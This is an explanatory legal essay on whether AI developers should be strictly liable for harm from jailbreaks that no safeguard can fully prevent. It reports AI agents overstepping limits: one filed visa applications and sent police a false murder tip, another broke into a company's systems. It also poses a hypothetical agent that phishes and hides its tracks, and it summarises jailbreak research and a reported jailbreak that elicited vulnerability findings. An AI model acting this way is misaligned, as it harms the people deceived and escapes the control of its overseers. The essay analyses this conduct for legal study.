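# Strict liability for AI developers when jailbreaks cannot be fully prevented

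## Fault, strict liability and the argument from unpreventable jailbreaks

Tort law is the part of civil law that decides when a person or company that has harmed someone must pay compensation. In the United States, judges have made most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. It applies to new activities even if no legislature has mentioned them, so it already covers AI developers, the companies that train AI models and decide whether and how to release them. Before release, a developer usually adds safeguards so that the model refuses certain requests, and some users then look for ways around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer's safeguards are there to prevent. In an example too minor for anyone to sue over, a developer trains a tutoring model to give pupils hints but never finished homework answers, and a pupil gets the answers by wording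 a request in a way the developer had not foreseen.

People do sue when a safeguard fails to protect them from a criminal. If someone jailbreaks a model to commit a crime, the criminal is the obvious defendant but may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so the victim may sue the developer instead. A court would ordinarily ask whether the developer had been careless, but some lawyers think this is the wrong question for jailbreaks. No safeguard can stop all of them, they argue, so a developer may take all reasonable care and still have its model used for a crime. If only careless developers had to pay, that victim would be left with the loss. These lawyers prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

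In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, a Fortune column of 13 October, Kahn (2026) linked the growing interest in strict liability for AI developers to a series of incidents with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic had just disclosed that an internal agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Senators from both parties were by then pressing for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Anthropic's agent misbehaved without a jailbreak, but jailbreaks raise much the same question of who pays when precautions fail.

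### Negligence

The default rule in tort is negligence, or fault-based liability, under which a defendant pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) lists the four elements a claimant must prove (duty, breach, causation and damages) and notes that they vary little from state to state.

Duty comes first and is seldom hard to show when someone has been physically injured. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty, even without a contract, to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, which can include a stranger who has never used its model. The duties are narrower for other kinds of injury, such as damage to reputation or emotional harm.

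A defendant commits a breach when it fails to take reasonable care. Courts look at precedent and expert opinion to decide what a reasonable company would have done. If the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people from the sort of harm that occurred, courts often treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of breach. Falling short of the industry's safety standards and customs also counts heavily against a defendant.

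To prove causation, the claimant must show that proper care would have prevented the harm. If a criminal used the AI to cause the harm, the developer can also argue that the criminal's act breaks the chain of causation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to accept that argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies have themselves publicly warned about misuse. The remaining element, damage, means a kind of loss that the law compensates, most clearly bodily injury or damaged property.

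Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which all four elements are plausibly present. A company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. The criminal could not have done this without the model, or with a model that had reasonably effective safeguards. The company owed a duty to the owners of the damaged machines and breached it by releasing the model carelessly.

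The claim depends on the missing safeguards, though. If the worm, the criminal and the victims were the same but the company's safeguards were as good as any in the industry, the victims would lose the fact that proved breach, and probably the one that proved causation as well.

### Strict liability and enterprise liability

Under strict liability, the claimant must still show that the defendant's activity caused the harm but does not have to prove breach, so the defendant cannot escape liability by proving that it was careful. US law reserves this rule for a few classes of case. The most relevant here is abnormally dangerous activities, which older cases call ultrahazardous. These activities carry a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and courts identify them using a test with several factors.

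Blasting is the textbook example of strict liability. On 27 November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for the City of New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. The owner, Spano, said the blast had wrecked the building, and a customer, Davis, said it had damaged his car, which was there for repair. Neither tried to prove at trial that the contractors had been negligent. The trial judge awarded Spano about $4,400 and Davis $329, but two appeal courts ruled against them because a New York precedent from 1893 required proof of negligence unless the blast had thrown rocks or other material onto the claimant's land.

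New York's highest court overruled the precedent. In *Spano v. Perini Corp*, Chief Judge Fuld (1969) wrote that the question was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage", the blaster or the innocent neighbour, not whether blasting was lawful or proper. Since blasting involves a substantial risk "no matter the degree of care exercised", he saw no reason to let the blaster impose that risk on others without being liable for the damage. Spano and Davis did not win outright, because the court sent the case back for a decision on whether the explosion had caused the damage. The contractors' expert had blamed poor maintenance for the state of the garage.

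The other stock example is the kept tiger. Mosella Schaffer raised Siberian tigers on her farm in Indiana. In December 1995 a regular visitor, Scott Irvine, who had been drinking, put his fingers through the wire to pet a male tiger, as he and others had done before. The tiger pulled his arm through the fence, and he needed six operations. Judge Chezem (1997), in *Irvine v. Rare Feline Breeding*, held that Indiana law makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable, "even with proper care". Strict liability rules out proper care as a defence but leaves others available. The keeper has a defence if the injured person knowingly and unreasonably came within the animal's reach, and whether Irvine had done so was still in dispute.

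Chezem borrowed the reason for the rule from another judge, Richard Posner, and his hypothetical of a tiger kept in a backyard. The law is meant to make the owner take care that the tiger does not escape, but also "consider seriously the possibility of getting rid of the tiger altogether". An owner who could always plead due care would have little reason to do the latter. Posner was concerned with what the keeper will decide beforehand, whereas Fuld asked who ought in fairness to bear a loss that has already happened. Advocates of strict liability for AI draw on both justifications.

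Enterprise liability extends this reasoning from unusual dangers to business in general. It holds that a business should bear the accident losses typical of its activity as a cost of doing business. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue proposes a version for physical injuries. The makers and deployers of AI systems would pay for every such injury arising from the systems' use, regardless of fault, and recover the expense through the price of the product.

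### Weil's careful developer

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagined OpenAI preparing to release GPT-5. The company does all the standard fine-tuning (further training that shapes how the model responds), red-teaming (having people attack the safeguards before outsiders can) and evaluation (testing what the model can do). After release, somebody jailbreaks the model and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable to the victims, even if its engineers had known that the guardrails were unlikely to last. He adds that engineers have known this about their existing guardrails.

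Knowing about a danger and going ahead does not by itself establish negligence. The knowledge mainly helps a claimant show that the harm was foreseeable, and breach is a separate element. In *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column on the lawsuits facing the industry, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence of foreseeability for the lawyers who sue them. They also report that defence lawyers will reply that the companies spoke about the dangers often and took pains to protect users. On Weil's account, this reply would usually defeat a negligence claim, provided that the companies took the precautions customary in the industry.

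Weil's explanation is that courts ask a narrow question about care. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others on the road. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether the developer had used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built and released such a model when so little was known about making it safe. Yet that second question may be the more important one. In the Noema essay, Weil considers a model that could help someone attack a city's power grid, and whose developer has installed the best safeguards available. If those are still inadequate, he writes, the responsible course may be to hold the model back until better ones exist.

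Negligence is also hard to prove, because the claimant has to identify a specific precaution that the developer did not take and that would have prevented the injury. Weil gives the example of an agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks, so that a careful user would notice nothing. No one jailbroke the agent and no human intended the crime, but its victims, like the victims of the scam, would have to identify the missing precaution, and there may not be one.

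Weil proposes treating the creation of powerful and poorly understood AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would then be liable for all foreseeable harms that result from what makes the activity dangerous, whatever precautions it had taken. His reasoning is closer to Posner's than to Fuld's, since he argues that companies that do not bear the costs of their risks will take too many of them. He says that courts can and should adopt this approach, not that they already have. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

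### The argument in five premises

Other writers have made the impossibility of perfect safeguards central to the case for strict liability. Porcaro (2026) wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* after a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He argues that guardrails are "bound to be imperfect", so advanced AI carries a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and he asks why the law should not class it with dynamite. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, an October 2026 article for practising lawyers, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The full argument, applied to jailbreaks, has five premises.

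1. No feasible precaution makes a released model immune to jailbreaks.
2. Negligence needs a reasonable precaution that the developer did not take and that would have prevented the harm.
3. So a careful developer is not at fault for the jailbreaks that remain.
4. The victims should not bear that loss; the business that created the risk should.
5. (Usually unstated.) No milder rule would do as well, and strict liability does not cost more than it gains.

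The conclusion is that developers should be strictly liable for the harm that jailbreaks of their models cause.

Premise (1) is the engineering claim that no developer can make a model robust enough to stop every jailbreak. Robustness is how well a model's safeguards hold against people who try to defeat them. Porcaro attributes this limit to the nature of the systems. A language model accepts any text a user types, its output can differ from one run to the next, and the field changes quickly.

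Premise (2) is a claim about law, and it combines the elements of breach and causation into one requirement. It relies partly on Weil's point about the SUV. A developer can always prevent jailbreaks of a model by never releasing it, so premise (2) lets a careful developer avoid liability only if courts do not count withholding the model as a reasonable precaution.

Premise (3) is meant to follow from (1) and (2), and it uses "fault" in the legal sense. The premise covers only jailbreaks that succeed even though the developer took reasonable care. A developer that skipped the usual testing cannot rely on it, and that developer's victims may not need strict liability.

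Premises (1), (2) and (3) do not establish that anybody should pay. Negligence law leaves some losses with the victim, and a developer could accept all three premises and rest its defence on them. Premise (4), which turns the argument against the developer, is a moral claim that courts have already made about explosives. In an old gunpowder case that Fuld quotes, a magazine had blown up and damaged the neighbouring property. The court reasoned that the usual protection for careful businesses did not apply to a danger that "the greatest degree of care and vigilance" could not avert. The New York Supreme Court's *Heimer v Johnson Drake Piper* (1966) quotes another explosives ruling to similar effect. On that view, fault has never been the only ground of liability, and the owner of the business should bear the loss rather than a third person whose only connection with the explosion was being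 harmed by it.

Short versions of the argument tend to go from (4) straight to the conclusion. But someone could accept (4) and still prefer to shift the loss another way, such as through a stricter form of negligence or a compensation fund. They might also fear that strict liability would keep useful models from the public. Premise (5) has to address both objections.

Weil, unlike most, argues for parts of it. In 2024 Anthropic suggested to Californian lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. Weil objects that best practice in an unsolved field may not be good enough, so a developer could follow it and still do great harm without paying. He reasons that under strict liability, if the benefits of faster development outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should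 be willing to pay for the harm and continue at roughly the same pace. They would slow down only where expected liability began to rival the benefits, which is when he thinks they should. Porcaro adds that judges and juries would no longer have to decipher cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care had required.

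## What "no feasible precaution" can mean

Premise (1), that no feasible precaution makes a released model immune to jailbreaks, sounds like a single engineering claim. But people who call a jailbreak-proof model infeasible can mean at least four different things:

- Nobody can guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold against every input (the no-guarantee claim).
- Whatever safeguards a developer adds, some jailbreaks will still do harm (the no-zero claim).
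- Any further safeguard would cost more than the harm it would prevent (the cost claim).
- The model is too dangerous to release in any form, even with the best safeguards (the no-release claim).

Bicycle locks raise the same issues. No manufacturer can prove that thieves will never beat its lock, and in practice thieves beat some locks of every make. Whether the owner of a stolen bicycle should have bought a better lock is a separate question that depends on what the better lock cost and how much theft it would have prevented. Some bicycles are too valuable to leave on the street with any lock.

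The argument for strict liability depends on the cost claim because, according to premise (3), a careful developer is not at fault for the jailbreaks that remain, and a developer is careful only if it has taken the precautions that were worth taking. A cyclist who ties up his bicycle with string has not been careful, even though no lock is unbeatable. Most of the published evidence on jailbreaks, however, supports the no-guarantee and no-zero claims instead.

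### Proofs that a jailbreak exists

Some of that evidence is mathematical. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. Training can shrink the ill-behaved component's weight, α. They prove that as long as α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave about as badly as that component. The prompt need not be very long, because the length guaranteed to suffice grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds only a fixed amount to that length. When they tested agreeableness in a version of Meta's Llama 2, about three sentences were enough.

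The proof applies only if the model really divides into two components that differ enough to tell apart, its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed while people use it, and prompts can be as long as the theorem requires. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail, since a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to subvert. The theorem does not cover behaviours that training has removed altogether, or the separate filters and monitoring that developers now put around their models.

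Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters that check a model's answers for forbidden meaning. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible form the user specifies, and that the user may know how to reverse it. A filter that sees only the finished text then cannot tell a harmless answer from a disguised forbidden one, so it must either allow everything or block everything. They acknowledge that real models may not be able to follow every such instruction, although extra tools bring them closer.

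Glukhov and colleagues also describe a filter that would avoid the problem by letting through only answers from a list approved in advance. Developers could already build this filter, but it would make the model much less useful, so even here the engineering result leads back to the question of how much usefulness to give up for safety. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend treating jailbreaks as computer security specialists treat other unsolvable problems, and reducing the risk with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

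Both theorems are about the worst case: they establish that a successful input exists, but not how many people will find one or how much damage those people will do. Wolf's theorem could apply equally to a model that criminals jailbreak every hour and to one that a team of experts breaks once in ten years, a difference that would matter a great deal to victims, insurers and courts.

Security engineers have good reason to consider the worst case anyway. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. That makes it hard to estimate how much harm a further safeguard would prevent, so a claim that the safeguard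 would cost more than that harm is as hard to refute as it is to prove. Qi and colleagues add that safeguards can be worth having even if a determined attacker can break them, because they still reduce accidental harm.

### What testers have found

The claim that jailbreaks cannot be fully prevented rests more on testing than on theorems. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, summarised two years of its work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It had found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it had tested. For some kinds of malicious request, though, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government described this as an increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets round a model's safety rules in general, from minutes to several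 hours between model generations.

The institute found a way to jailbreak every model it tested, but the jailbreaks became much harder to find. Only the first finding bears on the claim that jailbreaks cannot be fully prevented. The second matters more for liability, because a safeguard that turns minutes of work into hours will deter some attackers, and a developer that could have added it cheaply may have to explain why it did not.

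Developers say much the same about perfect robustness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) stated that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks, and compared this to ordinary software, which is never free of vulnerabilities either. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it had just come out of a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak. But the institute, which sells no models, had found nothing to contradict the claim.

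### The White House and Anthropic

Porcaro's essay supports its remark about imperfect guardrails by linking to a WIRED report on that dispute. The White House reportedly wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

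On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either version, on national security grounds. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, Anthropic objected that no company could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic said it aimed instead to ensure that any jailbreak was either narrow in what it unlocked or very expensive to produce. It also monitored use so that it could shut down attacks that succeeded.

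A senior administration official gave a different account, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that was the real complaint, it was closer to an accusation of negligence than a demand for perfection. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which makes it hard to know which standard the government was applying.

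The two sides settled for something well short of immunity to jailbreaks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a "fragile truce". The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic calls such deliberate overblocking a safety margin. A wider margin catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

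The government also had a choice about the form of release. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A developer that cannot make a model safe enough for the public may still be able to do so for a few dozen known customers. A defense of the no-release claim must rule out these restricted releases too, and evidence that people can jailbreak a public model is not enough to do that.

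### How much care is reasonable

To illustrate the cost claim, suppose a developer can choose between four levels of safeguards for one model. The cost of each level includes everything people give up for it, such as the value honest users lose when the model refuses them. Expected harm is the average yearly loss to victims of jailbreaks. An expected harm of 25 million dollars could mean 25 frauds a year of a million dollars each, or a one-in-forty annual chance of a billion-dollar disaster.

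| Safeguards (invented figures, millions of dollars a year) | Total cost | Expected harm | Cost plus harm | Extra cost of this step | Harm this step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Basic | 5 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Better | 15 | 25 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Strongest | 45 | 20 | 65 | 30 | 5 |

A precaution is cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The basic safeguards cost 5 million and prevent 60 million in expected harm. The better ones cost another 10 million and prevent another 15 million, so both are justified. The strongest safeguards would cost a further 30 million and prevent only 5 million more. On an economic view of reasonable care, the developer should therefore stop at the better safeguards, where the sum of cost and expected harm is lowest. The 25 million of expected harm that remains is the residual risk.

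A developer that stops at "basic" is at fault, because it has saved itself 10 million while costing other people 15 million. The imperfection of all safeguards is no excuse. Safeguards are imperfect in every row of the table, including the first, so their imperfection doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

If no safeguard brings expected harm to zero, some residual risk remains even for a developer that does everything it should. But the no-zero claim doesn't establish how large that risk is. If it were 25 thousand dollars a year instead of 25 million, careful developers would leave few victims uncompensated, and the case for changing the law on their account would be much weaker. The claim also doesn't establish whether the developer in a particular lawsuit had reached "better".

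The no-release claim depends on the model's benefits, which the table leaves out. If the model's total benefit to everyone concerned were less than 40 million dollars a year, releasing it would do more harm than good at every level of safeguards. Whether a court would then call the release itself careless is a separate legal question.

### Where real developers stand

Nobody has figures this neat for a real model, but there are signs that some developers stop too early. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models and reported how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting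 only of defences that other developers already run in production.

Those defences are feasible in the engineering sense, and competitors evidently think them worth paying for. A developer that leaves them out looks more like the one at "basic" than the one at "better". This is an inference, because FAR.AI measured the attacker's costs and not the harm to victims. A less capable model might do less damage once jailbroken, which would make the same defences worth less. Still, victims of a $300 jailbreak may not need strict liability if they can point to a safeguard that a rival was already using.

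Anthropic's new classifier may be an example of the opposite. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If so, blocking Fable from doing the same would prevent very little harm, while the extra refusals would inconvenience many programmers. That resembles the step from "better" to "strongest", which reasonable care does not require. However, this assessment comes from Anthropic, as does the report that US Department of Commerce researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

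### Why "infeasible" needs a date

The figures in the table would change over time. Suppose engineers find a cheaper way to build the strongest safeguards, and the total cost of those safeguards falls from 45 to 18. Moving up from "better" then costs 3 and prevents 5 in harm, so reasonable care requires it. A developer that stays at "better" is now at fault, even though its own conduct hasn't changed. The UK institute measured a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, which suggests that real defences can improve quickly enough for this to matter.

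More capable models can have the same effect by raising the harm. Suppose next year's model would do ten times as much damage at every level, while the safeguards cost the same. The step to "strongest" now costs 30 and prevents 50 in harm, so the developer must take it. The residual risk still rises from 25 to 200, because even the strongest safeguards leave a fifth of the harm that would occur without any. Developers could therefore take more care every year while their victims' losses grew.

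The harm from a jailbreak can also decrease without any change to the safeguards. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, published in July 2026, measures what an attacker gains over the other tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, on the assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

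A developer that says a safeguard was infeasible has to say when it was infeasible. Anthropic released Fable 5 without its new classifier on 9 June and had the classifier working by the end of the month. Developers that run their models on their own servers can keep adding safeguards after release, so the relevant date might be that of the attack rather than the release. The date also matters for the state-of-the-art defence in product liability, which depends on what was technically possible at the time.

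## Whether negligence fails when safeguards cannot be perfect

In the safeguards table, a developer that stops at "better" still exposes other people to $25 million of expected harm a year. Premises (2) and (3) imply that the victims cannot recover any of it in negligence. That is true only if the developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and legal scholars disagree about whether keeping a model off the market can count as a reasonable precaution.

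### The Hand formula

The economic view of reasonable care underlying the table goes back to Learned Hand, a federal judge in New York. In 1947 he had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge unattended before it broke loose. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under this test, now called the Hand formula, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B is less than P × L.

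In that form, the formula assumes that the precaution would remove the risk. Safeguards against jailbreaks only reduce it, so P has to be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability. Suppose the harm in the table is a single billion-dollar disaster, with an annual probability of 4% under the basic safeguards and 2.5% under the better ones. That reduction of 1.5 percentage points is worth $15 million a year, and the better safeguards cost an extra $10 million, so the developer has to add them. The strongest safeguards lower the probability by another 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $5 million a year, but they cost a further $30 million, so the developer may leave them out.

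The comparison should weigh each increase in spending on safeguards against the additional harm it prevents. A claimant's lawyer might instead compare the strongest safeguards with having none at all. Those safeguards cost 45 million and prevent 80 million of harm, so they seem easily justified. But the developer could prevent 75 million of that harm by spending only 15 million, so the remaining 30 million of spending prevents only 5 million more.

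In a real case, a jury would usually decide what was reasonable, and it would not have a table of figures to work from. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes what the jury would expect. A developer would have to know the techniques in common use, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few others had put into practice. Following the rest of the industry would not be enough if the whole industry took too little care. Qi and colleagues point out that a developer can argue that the industry has no settled best practice for stopping jailbreaks. That argument was stronger when they wrote in 2024 than it is now that FAR.AI has listed defences that several developers already run.

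Choi also considers the more lenient standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their field. Where there are several schools of thought, they may follow a minority one. Choi thinks this standard is arguably a better fit for AI while practices are changing so fast. The choice of standard could make a large difference to victims. If every developer stopped at "basic", they would all be negligent under the Hand formula but not under a standard based on custom, which would leave victims with 40 million of expected harm from each such model instead of 25 million.

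The Hand formula also applies to the precaution of withholding the model altogether. Suppose the model's total benefit to everyone concerned is 30 million dollars a year. Withholding it would lose that benefit but save the 15 million that the better safeguards cost, so the burden, B, is 15 million. It would also prevent the remaining 25 million in expected harm. Since 15 is less than 25, releasing the model is negligent under the formula. If the benefit were 100 million, B would be 85 million and release would be reasonable. The break-even point is a benefit of 40 million.

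Nothing in the arithmetic separates a decision about safeguards from a decision about release. Weil thinks that courts will separate them anyway.

### Weil's prediction about courts

Weil bases this prediction on his SUV example, in which a court asks how carefully the driver drove but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In an interview with Filan (2024), *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that if courts looked at AI just as narrowly, a claimant could not normally argue that a developer should have built an AI for science and engineering instead of a general language model, or that it should not have released a system of this general kind. Weil would like a developer that is unsure whether a model is safe to wait, perhaps six months, until researchers have better tools for examining it, but he thinks negligence law gives it little reason to do so.

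Weil told Filan that a negligence claim could succeed if, say, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took some standard precaution, Meta did not, and Meta's system then hurt somebody, because the victim could point to the missing precaution. But he thinks developers would still take too much risk even if they paid for every breach that anyone could prove.

Weil puts the point more strongly in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript dated July 2026. He writes that when failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent" rather than from inadequate precautions, "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. The quotations appear in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation that tries to refute them.

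Weil's description fits an agent that unexpectedly turns to fraud better than it fits a jailbreak. Developers can predict that people will jailbreak their models, even if they cannot predict how. They can also nearly always do more to prevent it, such as blocking a wider range of requests, if they are willing to inconvenience more honest users. For jailbreaks, then, "no reasonable precaution" has to mean that no further precaution was worth the burden. A court could still find the developer at fault at "basic". It would not run out of safeguards to ask for until "better", where a finding of negligence would depend on whether the court may consider the decision to release the model.

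### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and was one of van der Merwe's co-authors, thinks that it may. He defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers, though with some changes. (One would let a jury infer fault from certain egregious malfunctions.)

Economists distinguish between the care level, which is how carefully someone does something, and the activity level, which is whether and how much they do it. Weil claims that negligence law regulates the care level but not the activity level. Ramakrishnan answers that most risky decisions fit either description. Releasing a model despite a large residual risk could be described as too much releasing of models, but it could equally be described as a lack of care in the business of developing and releasing them, which he finds the more natural description. Limiting a model to vetted customers,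 as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 at the government's request, is just as ambiguous, because it is both a safeguard and a smaller release. If courts refused to consider any decision that could be called a choice about activity level, they would have to ignore some ordinary precautions.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that Weil's comparison is misleading. His example is a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, and so puts more pedestrians at risk. Few judges would let a jury hold the driver liable for that choice. He argues that this is because society accepts this sort of risk from driving, but has not given AI developers similar permission to release a system that may do serious harm in ways they can neither predict nor prevent. Jurors also would not hear about care levels and activity levels. Under California's standard instruction, a person is negligent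 if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, which could include releasing a dangerous model.

This is persuasive about what courts can do, but the decided cases are better evidence of what they will do, which is what Weil is predicting.

### A cricket ground and a diet drug

Ramakrishnan cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Bessie Stone was standing outside her house when a cricket ball hit her. A batsman had struck it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Stone sued the club. Its members knew that balls occasionally reached the road, and Lord Porter thought the evidence showed six in 38 years.

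One line in Lord Reid's speech helps Ramakrishnan because it clearly states that carrying on an activity can itself be negligent. If cricket on a ground creates a substantial risk, Reid said, "then it should not be played there at all". But the club won. The judges thought the risk of injury was too small for a reasonable person to guard against, and Lord Porter remarked that some risk is "an ordinary incident of life, even when all due care has been" taken. Reid's line was therefore about a more dangerous ground than the one in this case, though he regarded the case as borderline, according to The Daily Star's article *Cricket in the Dock*.

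The other case, *Lance v. Wyeth*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 2014, is closer to product release. Wyeth, a drug company, sold an appetite suppressant called Redux. A woman who had taken it for several months in 1997 died of a lung disease in 2004. Her family blamed the drug and mainly claimed that Wyeth had been negligent in selling it and in not withdrawing it sooner. Wyeth argued that a drug company could be liable only for impurities in a drug or for inadequate warnings. Justice Saylor framed the issue as whether drug companies were immune from every other claim that they had lacked due care.

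How Appealing, a legal news blog, reported at the time that the court had decided by four votes to two that they were not. The family could go ahead with claims that Wyeth had negligently designed and marketed the drug. Mondaq's *Lance v Wyeth A New Cause of Action in Pennsylvania* pointed out that the majority did not treat a safer alternative design as an absolute requirement for such a claim. This matters for premise (2) because if a claimant does not always have to describe a safer version of the product, a developer cannot always defend itself by showing that no safer version was possible. Bexis (2014), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, highlighted the majority's view that negligence is a more flexible basis for a claim than strict product liability. The duty of care ranges from giving a warning to taking the product off the market.

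*Lance* still offers less to the victim of a jailbreak than it seems to. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, which decided the case, summarised it a month later in *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014). A company may breach its duty by selling a drug if it knew or should have known that the drug was too dangerous for any patient. Hardly any AI model would meet that description. In the table, a model with a total benefit of $30 million a year does more harm than good, yet it may be excellent for nearly all of its users. The harm falls on strangers whom a few users attack. In *Lance*, the person who took the drug, Redux, was also the one at risk, so the court did not have to weigh one group's benefits against another group's injuries. A court could cover jailbreak victims only by extending *Lance*.

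Neither case ended with a finding that somebody had been negligent merely by carrying on an activity. The cricket club was not liable, and the Pennsylvania court decided only that the family could try to prove its claim. The cases show that such a finding is possible but give no reason to think it is common. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before they reach a jury, because the judges doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or other branches of government. He also quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a court may decide that a company had no duty where the only complaint is that it manufactured a product.

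Judges have been especially ready to do this where a customer's misuse caused the injury. The Restatement's examples are sellers of cars and guns, who can foresee that some buyers will drive recklessly or shoot people. Courts have still been reluctant to let juries decide whether a seller should have screened its customers, and have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether a buyer has a driving licence. Ramakrishnan thinks that developers should owe some duty to the victims of misuse, and that courts may need to limit it carefully. He finds it easier to justify liability when a model encourages a child to commit suicide or steals on its own initiative. His reply to Weil is therefore stronger for models that misbehave by themselves than for jailbreaks, where a criminal has worked to defeat the developer's safeguards.

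### What developers have pleaded

Ramakrishnan also looked for lawsuits over a model's dangerous behaviour in which the AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. In every lawsuit he found, the developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions.

His example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself after using ChatGPT, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged him. It also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, that the model had passed, and that the company had taken "reasonable steps, including building safety guardrails into its models".

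Ramakrishnan infers that developers do not expect an impossibility defence to work. He thinks it could even backfire. A company that said it had known about a serious danger, had been unable to reduce it and had released the model anyway would risk punitive damages, the extra sums courts award for outrageous or reckless conduct.

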